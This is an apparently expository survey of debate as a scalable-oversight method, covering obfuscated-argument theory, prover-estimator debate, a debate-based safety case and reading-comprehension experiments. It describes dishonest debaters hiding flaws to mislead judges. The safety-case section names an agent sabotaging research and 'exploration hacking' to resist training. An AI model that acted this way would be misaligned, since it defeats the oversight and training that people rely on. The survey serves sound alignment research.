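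Not knowing where the flaw is puts the honest debater at a large disadvantage. If one step out of N is faulty and the judge checks k different steps at random, the chance of finding the faulty step is k/N, so an even chance requires checking 500,000 steps in an argument of a million. A debater who knew where it was could lead the judge to it by halving the argument 20 times. Random checks work much better if the argument fails only when many steps are wrong. With 1,000 faulty steps in a million, about 690 checks give an even chance of finding one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can be trusted when the argument is either short enough for a search to find a single flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

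### A physics argument with a hidden flaw

One of the clearest physics cases arose when Barnes was playing both debaters in a puzzle about two pipes squirting water. Barnes believed that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side nevertheless had an argument that it would squirt farther from one of them:

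- The water squirts farther from one pipe.
  - The pressure is higher in that pipe.
    - By Bernoulli's principle, faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure if its height does not change.
    - The principle applies because no energy is lost.
  - Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.

Barnes was fairly sure that the conclusion was wrong but could not say which step was mistaken. A judge might have found the point about perpetual motion more convincing. But the researchers wanted judges to decide debates on one small claim, because judges are unlikely to be good at weighing two large arguments in a field they do not understand.

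Barnes and Christiano later wrote that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and they published several as trees. One supports the wrong answer "It speeds up". It rests on two subquestions, both answered "yes", and each of those rests on further subquestions. Nothing at the early branches indicates which side contains the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without examining every point.

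The honest trees were also worrying. In two partial examples, less than half of the tree already had about 30 points. At the ends of the branches, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim about unfamiliar physics to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect.

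### The retreat to MA

The hope had been that debaters with limited computing power could still handle huge problems. An AI system might solve such a problem using compact concepts of its own, and debate would let it unpack just the part the judge needed to see. Barnes and Christiano called this hope "overly optimistic". They wrote that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power.

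Debaters limited to polynomial time can support only conclusions in the complexity class MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin supplies a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random choices, with a small chance of error. MA is like NP with a randomized check, and most researchers believe it is much smaller than PSPACE or NEXP.

A reader of the second report suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and quote from each other's. Barnes replied that this would work and was close to how debate would probably run in practice, but that it only covers arguments short enough to write down. With enough computing power to check every step, a complicated debate may be unnecessary, because the two sides could write out their proofs and a model trained to imitate human judgment could look for mistakes.

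The limit matters because experts can reasonably be confident of many things they could not prove step by step to a layperson. A physicist may know from experience that a problem is easier to solve using energy than using forces. A model may likewise rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. In a debate, it could claim that the rule worked on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to challenge either half, but neither debater would remember enough of the data to do so. Barnes and Christiano hoped that other methods could cover this kind of knowledge.

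They thought that amplification, which also relies on splitting questions, might have the same limit. Its equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model does not know how to answer. In a reply to another reader, Barnes argued that a bad split that leads to a wrong answer can look just like a good one unless someone examines the whole tree of questions.

Brown-Cohen and Irving, in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), later formalized how much extra work obfuscated arguments can require. Suppose an AI system can solve a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. A debate that expands only the disputed step needs about 2,000 steps, compared with a million for the full argument. But if exactly one of the first 1,000 steps is wrong and neither side knows which, the honest debater has to check them all,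 so the debate no longer saves any work. Theorists have since designed protocols to avoid this.

### How much the experiments established

The December report states that dishonest debaters can often make such arguments, but the published evidence is informal. It consists of example debates and argument trees, mostly on physics, from a small group of researchers and contractors. Neither report gives the number of debates or the share that judges got right, so readers can't tell how far the final rules fell short of the 90% target, or how often obfuscation was the reason.

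The researchers took steps to make the tests harder and fairer. They accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* advertised for people skilled at deception to argue against trained honest debaters, starting with a small pilot. Neither report includes results from a larger trial of this kind.

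In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Barnes cautioned that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this." The team had written some obfuscated arguments and judged by eye that they would be hard to refute. Barnes did not think this should necessarily convince others, but was pessimistic and considered debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped. In reply to a reader's question, Barnes said that other experts had not systematically tried to find the flaws. An expert might at least notice that an argument in mechanics was oddly roundabout, but Barnes would not have known what a normal argument looked like in quantum physics. It was less clear that obfuscation gave liars much extra help in free-form debates, where they already had many other tricks.

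Irving and colleagues had already recognised that the best strategy might be too hard for real debaters to compute, and the second report credits Irving and others with raising the general problem years earlier. The human debates added a reason to think that the problem could arise in ordinary language, on questions unrelated to cryptography. This undermines confidence that an honest debater can always expose a false argument, but it does not show how often AI debaters would find such arguments or win with them.

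## Debate theory rebuilt to resist obfuscation

Obfuscated arguments work because the honest debater has to find a flaw that neither side can locate. Theorists have since tried making debaters write out the entire argument, so that no flaw can be hidden, and changing the rules so that the honest side can win without finding the flaw. The proofs for both approaches rest on conditions that real questions may not meet.

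### Writing out the whole argument

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limited the work required of both the honest debater and the judge, whereas the 2018 theorem limited only the judge's work. Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which require human judgment. The honest debater may use only a little more than T steps (T log T in the simplest case) and must still beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge may ask people for only a fixed number of judgments, however large T is.

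The theory treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. The debaters predict its answers from what they have learned about people, and only the judge's questions go to real people. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of the task. The other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step with at most one question to a person. Bob can find a wrong step by redoing the task alongside Alice, so obfuscation doesn't help her.

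People disagree, so the main theorem allows random answers. In the paper's example, a researcher asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, Alice states the probability that a human rater would see such a flaw, say 3/4. She and Bob then draw a random number to decide whether the review counts the study as flawed. Each contributes part of the number, so neither controls it. If Bob thinks 3/4 is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge asks a sample of raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

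Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long task. The theorem therefore assumes that the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times the largest error in any single step. The number of human judgments then grows with K² and does not depend on T. But with the constants in the printed protocol, the judge would need about 20 million samples even if K were 1. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

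The larger limitation, which Barnes had already pointed out, is that the argument must be short enough to write down in steps a person could check. Expanding only the disputed steps would save work but make obfuscation possible again.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem her argument relies on. In a dispute like the RSA-2048 example, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product, and because he knows the answer, he can expose a bluff. But for some puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions, making a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. A reader also pointed out that the fresh copy could answer that it doesn't know.

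### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, builds the argument. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, and never has to say where the mistake is. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
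2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the claim above them would then be true. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the size of the gap. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
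5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the players repeat the process from step 2.
6. At the bottom level, a person judges the last claim. Alice gains or loses by the same rule, with the person's verdict in place of the random draw.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Now suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, nine true and one false, and neither player has any idea which one is false. Under the older rules, Bob had to pick a subclaim to challenge, so Alice won nine times out of ten. Here Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This agrees with his earlier estimate that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. Each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true, and if a person then judges the one Alice picks, her results look like this:

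| Verdict on the subclaim | Chance | Alice had said "too low" | Alice had said "too high" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 90% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| False | 10% | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

Alice can't benefit from a flaw she herself can't find. She would have done better to answer the main question truthfully and collect the reward in step 1.

### Stability and the theorem

The protocol also has to let Alice win when she is right and Bob is wrong, and this requires a condition called stability. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, giving each subclaim at most a probability ε of having the wrong value gives the conclusion at most a probability ρε of changing:

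P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose 8 of 12 studies found a drug effective, and the claim is that most studies did. If two of those eight, chosen at random, turn out to be worthless, only 6 of the 12 still support the claim, which is not a majority. A 25% chance of error in each of the eight studies therefore produced a 100% chance of error in the conclusion, so ρ is 4. An argument with 12 steps that must all hold is more fragile. One wrong step, chosen at random, ruins it, and each step had a 1/12 chance of being chosen, so ρ is 12.

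Stability stops Bob from spreading a large error thinly over many subclaims. If his probability for the main claim is off by 80 percentage points and ρ is 4, then to stay consistent he must be off by at least 20 points on some subclaim, and by at least 5 points somewhere on the level below. Alice follows the largest error down until a person judges it. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ at each level, so Bob's small error at the bottom carries the same penalty as a large one higher up.

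The theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of levels and R Alice's expected reward.

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are ρ-stable, she can ensure that R ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can ensure that R ≤ P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η. Bob can make η smaller by using more computation.

Soundness holds even if Alice's splits are unstable and her subclaims are impossible to check. So if Alice has stable arguments for the right answers, and she settles on a strategy before Bob adapts to it, her best strategy is to answer nearly every question correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training.

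The gain in efficiency depends on ρ being much smaller than q. With 12 subclaims at each of five levels, Bob would need about 250,000 debates to catch one flaw if he challenged subclaims at random. If ρ is 4, the new protocol gives a useful training signal after about 1,000. But the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), about 69 billion for 12 subclaims, so the theory works best when each claim is split into only a few subclaims.

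The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train one. It starts with uniform guesses and corrects them whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so the procedure cannot be run. The first version of the main theorem contained a mistake. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. Three researchers who later joined the project repaired the proof by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. The corrected paper appeared in July 2026.

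### True claims that have only unstable arguments

Some true claims may have no stable argument that Alice can find. Mathematical proofs are the obvious worry, since one wrong step can ruin them. An honest Alice then loses, just as a dishonest one does. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post announcing the work, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) replied that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because unstable arguments fail whether they are true or false. The post also reported a proof that enough independent evidence always yields a stable argument, but the corrected paper doesn't include that result.

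Barnes, who had worked on the human debates, praised the mathematics in a comment on the post but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscation. Barnes thought the original difficulty was telling long honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, and that rejecting everything suspicious had always been an option. Jacob Pfau, who worked on a related safety case, thought the result should matter more to people who had feared that obfuscation would let false answers win. They disagree partly about how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

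Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find several independent lines of evidence. The debaters in the 2020 experiments may have used poor tactics. The second was that a protocol might detect whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can often tell whether they would know where a flaw in a proof was, because their concepts let them check a proposed lemma quickly.

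Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain observations. They also argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on a long list of rough judgments.

Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the example with ten subclaims, she could pick the false one, say "too high" and gain 0.9. Irving replied that the theory assumes both players have similar abilities, as copies of one model would, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given. The guarantee fails if Alice is much stronger than Bob.

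### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what such an argument would need if it relied on debate training. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) team imagined a slightly superhuman AI agent doing research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages the research. To rule this out, the company would have to show that:

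- Training has produced debaters that play close to the best possible strategy. In particular, they must not be "exploration hacking", which means avoiding winning strategies so that training cannot reinforce them.
- Debaters that play this well give wrong answers only rarely. The protocol must resist obfuscated arguments, the relevant questions must have stable arguments, and human judges must not make too many systematic errors.
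- The error rate stays low after training. The company would keep holding debates about the agent's answers and actions, and keep training it on the results.
- The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster. Sabotage must take many bad actions, and separate runs must not be able to coordinate.

The first two requirements have the largest gaps. Buhl and colleagues knew of no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking, and they left the evidence for stability blank. Prover-estimator debate also lacks the defence against ambiguous wording that cross-examination provides. Buhl and colleagues judged the overall argument "not that strong with current techniques". The last requirement limits the sketch to settings where a few mistakes do little damage, which probably excludes the most dangerous uses of superhuman systems.

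### Judges who make systematic errors

Judges' random mistakes tend to average out over training, but consistent ones do not. One reader of the prover-estimator post imagined judges who always find gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones probable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to exploit this bias. If Bob gave accurate probabilities, the judge would mark him wrong, and if he copied the bias, his probabilities might contradict one another.

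*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), published by UK AISI, offers a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore overrule the judge on a share ε of questions with any answer he likes. If ε is 1% and the judge might face 10,000 questions, Bob can overrule 100 of them. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument would survive any set of errors that size, so an argument that depends on one human judgment will usually fail.

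It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how often human judges are wrong. They might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer almost every debate into that 1%. Measuring errors on the questions that debaters reach would avoid this problem, but researchers would then have to show that judges are reliable on some very strange questions.

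Bob must also commit to his choices, or he could overrule whatever was inconvenient. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob near the start of the debate and asking it which questions it would overrule. Sampling its answers would show whether it stays within the limit. However, the saved copy would have to foresee much of the debate.

A reader raised a harder problem with debates about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. The questions about that program may be such a small share of the total that Bob could overrule all of them. The same reader asked how anyone could choose ε without knowing the right answers. One reply suggested estimating it by giving larger teams of experts more time. Another suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it a little. This second method sets ε near the highest value that still allows useful work,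 but gives no assurance that people's real error rate is lower.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, measures a different quantity, called debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict when the honest side plays perfectly. For a calculation with s elementary logical operations, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, so doubling the number of operations raises this limit by one bit.

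The main theorem concerns problems n bits long, for which

PSPACE/poly = {problems with debate query complexity O(log n)}

PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with extra information that may depend on the question's length but not its content. So if a debate of reasonable length can settle a problem at all, a judge can settle it by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question of a million bits, the judge may need to read only about 20.

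Judges can't do much better. A judge who reads 10 bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, has only about 1,000 places in the text they could end up reading. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most about three bits.

These results measure only how much a judge reads, not how well the judge understands it. The judge in the theorem is a fixed rule that never makes a mistake, and its last task is to check a single logical operation. A person might have to decide whether a study has a serious flaw, which is much harder even though the answer may also be a single bit. Because the judge makes so few checks, one mistake can decide the whole debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions about human values among the open problems.

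### A first trial with language models

The papers on doubly-efficient debate and query complexity contain proofs but no experiments with models or people. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate.

The experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge. The estimator learned directly from those models' verdicts, while the prover was rewarded for exposing bad probabilities and for splits that led to correct answers.

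Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward was mostly negative and its behaviour barely changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also failed to learn reliably, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In one debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could see the passage.

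Guan and Hou's trial shows that the rewards alone were not enough to teach these models the game. They describe the failure as a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power as likely causes, and a prover that cannot write relevant subclaims doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The trial did not test whether the protocol resists obfuscation, because Guan and Hou did not build arguments with hidden flaws.

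Irving said in 2025 that most experiments since the human debates had been too weak to detect obfuscation, and that UK AISI hoped to run more trials with people and build datasets that test for it. Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible to the debaters but hidden from the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Independent evidence for that is hard to imagine, so the question is a good test of how often stable arguments exist.

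## Debates over a text the judge cannot fully read

In several experiments between 2022 and 2024, debaters had read a story that the judge either had not seen or had only a few minutes to skim. This gave them an advantage in information rather than intelligence. Two studies from 2022 found that debate didn't help judges, and two later ones found that it did. The results probably differ mostly because the studies compared debate with different things.

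### Stories as a stand-in for superior ability

All four studies took their questions from the same reading test, *QuALITY*. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected its 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts of up to 6,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s. To find the hard questions, they gave five people 45 seconds each to skim or search the text, and let three to five others read it without a time limit. About half of the questions counted as hard, meaning that most of the timed readers got them wrong and the untimed readers got them right. When three new readers answered each hard question, their majority answer was right 89.1% of the time.

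The debate experiments kept two of each question's four options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. One question asks for the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some humans. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters, who never appear in the story.

Fiction suits this purpose because anyone who reads the story can settle the question, which provides a ground truth, and a judge who hasn't read it can't fall back on general knowledge. Researchers also had few alternatives at the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that debate did not help in early trials without hidden text, whether the judge was as capable as the debaters or weaker. Valentine, a member of the team, wrote on the Alignment Forum that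 they had repeatedly tried judges weaker than GPT-4 and "didn't get anywhere with them".

Stories also suited the debaters, because a long story usually contains something quotable for either side. Models trained to be honest often gave up when told to defend a plainly wrong answer to a factual question. Using stories therefore made debate practical to study, but it also meant testing debate under conditions that favored it.

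### Two studies that found no benefit

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one answer or the other. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

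The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds with the full story. Depending on the round, they saw only the story, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. For about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong option tempting. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the arguments as well. The order was the same on the remaining questions, so quotations helped but adding arguments did not improve on them. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them partway through.

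The writers had worked independently, so neither side could point out the other's mistakes. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments by ten professional writers, kept only the better half of the 32 judges they tried out, and allowed five minutes per judgment.

With the story and the quotations, these judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and abstained on the rest. When they also had both rounds of arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Under those rules, judges were wrong 13.7% of the time without arguments and 13.3% with them.

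Poorly written arguments don't seem to explain the result. Team members rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and the averages were all above 7 out of 10. Some questions may have been poorly suited to debate because both answers could be partly right, as when a question asked about the mood of a story.

### Skilled human debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge had no direct access to the story. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could question both debaters, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The scoring rule rewarded honest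 probabilities and deducted a little for each extra round.

In the consultancy baseline, a single adviser had twice as much space per turn as a debater and defended an answer that was right half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the model argues for whatever answer it has to and the rater has nobody else to ask.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. The study did not test judges without help, but in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so unaided accuracy would presumably have been close to chance.

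The difference between debate and consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and adjusting for differences between judges left p at 0.0487. The researchers added consultancy months after the debates had begun, by which time the mix of participants had changed. The effect is probably real, but this study alone is weak evidence for it. Judges were also overconfident. When they gave an answer at least a 95% chance in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time, short of the goal that judges be right whenever they are confident.

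Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two.

### Model debaters with human and model judges

Khan and colleagues found a clear benefit with model debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo with the best-of-16 method. The model writes 16 versions of each argument, and a second model that has not read the story picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. Debates lasted three rounds. Each debater could write 150 words per round and a consultant 300, so the judge read about the same amount either way. Software marked whether each quotation matched the story exactly.

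After training and testing 30 people, the researchers kept 21 as judges, selecting them for agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. They made 953 judgments on 47 questions without seeing the stories, and were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, but on a separate set of 24 questions. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

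A GPT-4-Turbo judge that had not read the full story was right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. Given the full story, it was right 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the gap between no help and the full story, and consultancy closed about 10%.

| Study | What the judge could see | Debate | Consultancy | Without arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
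| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Full story for 90 seconds, quotations | 71.7% | Not tested | 68.0% (story), 73.3% (story and quotations) |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Full story for up to 5 minutes, quotations | 72.2% | Not tested | 74.8% (story and quotations) |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Only what debaters wrote and quoted | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Only what debaters wrote and quoted | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
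| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Only what debaters wrote and quoted | 88% | 78% | 60% (question only) |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | Only what debaters wrote and quoted | 76% | 54% | 48% (question only) |

The one-turn figures cover the questions whose wrong option had tempted both groups of readers. The two-turn figures come from the rounds with the weaker incentive to abstain, and abstentions count as not correct.

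### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

Khan and colleagues also tested how judges fare as debaters get better at winning. They built 20 debaters from four language models, using best-of-N selection with various numbers of drafts and a critic that suggests improvements. The debaters competed in a tournament, and each received an Elo rating, as chess players do. The rating is based on how often a debater persuades the judge and is calculated without reference to the correct answers.

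Debaters won more often when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The higher a debater's rating, the more often the judge picked the right answer. The same trend appeared with two other model judges.

In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This is partly arithmetic, because if a consultant defends the wrong answer half the time and always wins, the judge is right exactly half the time. In a debate one side has to lose, so persuasiveness does not force accuracy down in the same way.

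Khan and colleagues call the result "weak evidence" that debate between ideal players would bring out the truth. They selected persuasive arguments but did not train any debater to produce them, and the choice of language model affected the ratings more than anything else. Higher-rated debaters also used more genuine quotations, so the rating partly measured skill at finding evidence. In a smaller trial, human judges were less accurate with either of two low-rated debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. But their accuracy was about the same with both low-rated debaters, despite a gap of 139 rating points between the two, which suggests that people and models find different things persuasive.

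### Why the results turned positive

Michael and colleagues credit their result partly to debates with no fixed length, since a debater who may always face another reply has more reason not to lie. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in human debates came from judges who had stopped after one round, which gives this some support. However, the tests that varied the number of rounds used model judges, and these did not benefit from longer debates. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that accuracy was highest after one or two. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which trained its debaters on the same kind of task, found judges equally accurate after one turn and two.

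Debater skill affected the comparison with consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates, and it rarely engaged with its opponent. It was also a poor liar. When a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were still right 87% of the time. Skilled people helped judges more in debates and misled them more as consultants, which created the gap in judge accuracy between the two methods.

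However, skill is not a complete explanation. In Khan and colleagues' first trial, GPT-4 debaters without best-of-N selection led human judges to more accurate answers than consultants did, though the researchers had not matched the length of the transcripts. Skill also does not easily explain the earlier null results, because the team that reported them rated its writers' work highly.

Genuine quotations mattered in every study, including those that found no benefit from arguments. Khan and colleagues tested this directly with a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge's accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, because the dishonest debater could make things up. Accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote.

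That last result resembles the one-turn study, in which judges did slightly better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Adding arguments never helped when researchers made this comparison. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped a judge who already had the story and the best quotations from both sides. The later studies compared judges who saw a debate with judges who had no information or only a biased adviser, which left debate much more room to help.

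Comparisons with consultancy may also overstate debate's advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that consultancy can be artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. The paper argues instead for open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

### Whether debate only finds the right passage

If quotations account for most of the benefit in these comparisons, debate may be helping judges find evidence without helping them reason about it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes some of the gains to retrieval for this reason. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long texts, reuses some of the same stories and reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to answer most of the questions. Careful readers of the original test thought that only about a quarter of the hard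 questions needed a third of the text or more.

Of 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. The honest debater had usually chosen poor quotations when judges in that study got a debate wrong, and judges who got a consultancy wrong had usually failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. Bowman concedes in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that if a debate over one of these stories ran long enough, the debaters would end up quoting the whole story, and the judge could ignore their arguments.

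In Michael and colleagues' study, judges did better with debate even though human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for human consultants. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that debate works by showing the judge more of the text. A subtler version remains possible, in which the opponent helps mainly by revealing the one passage that a dishonest adviser would have left out.

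Michael and colleagues suggest that debate also makes claims more trustworthy when an opponent fails to refute them. In the question about the alien ship, for example, no quotation can prove that the story has no bounty hunters. But if the honest debater says there are none, and the opponent never quotes a line that mentions one, the judge has good reason to believe it. This reasoning from the opponent's silence is close to what Irving and colleagues hoped for in 2018. Nobody measured how often judges reasoned this way.

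Finding evidence is a large part of supervision. A person checking an AI system's advice on a new drug could not read all the relevant research, and would benefit from an opposing debater with a reason to look for what the advice left out. The studies support this use of debate fairly well, provided the judge can trust the quotations. They offer much less support for the larger hope that judges can follow arguments about things they could not understand alone, because the judges in these studies could have understood the whole story if they had been allowed to read it.

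Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, as they had been in the physics debates, but their design let debaters check any claim about the plot against a text short enough to read in under an hour. An honest debater therefore seldom had to admit that the opponent's argument contained a flaw nobody could find.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of this research as mixed. It reports that debate outperforms consultancy when the source text is hidden from the judge, but does not consistently outperform a judge answering directly when the judge can read the text.

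## Debates in which the judge sees the same evidence

In the story experiments, a debater could win by quoting a line that the judge had never seen. Irving and colleagues had in mind a harder case, where the judge can read the question, the answer and the evidence but still cannot tell whether the answer is right, like someone who reads every line of a program and misses the bug. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue that experiments should reproduce this case, because superhuman systems will probably surpass people in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, not just in what they have read. They also doubt that real judges will have software that certifies quotations as genuine.

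Visible evidence also makes the test harder for debate, because a judge who can see the whole problem may already do fairly well alone.

### Weak models judging a stronger one

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the judge could not see the article the questions were about, as in the earlier studies. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Those six covered college subjects, common misconceptions, graduate-level science, logic, mathematics solved with short programs, and image questions. In the logic task, for example, the judge chose between two chains of reasoning from the same made-up facts, one of them altered by swapping "is" and "is not". Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultants, and four models of varying ability served as judges.

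Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, including on the text questions where they saw the same evidence as the debaters. Debate compared much less favourably with a judge answering alone. On those text questions, it helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1). It reduced the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

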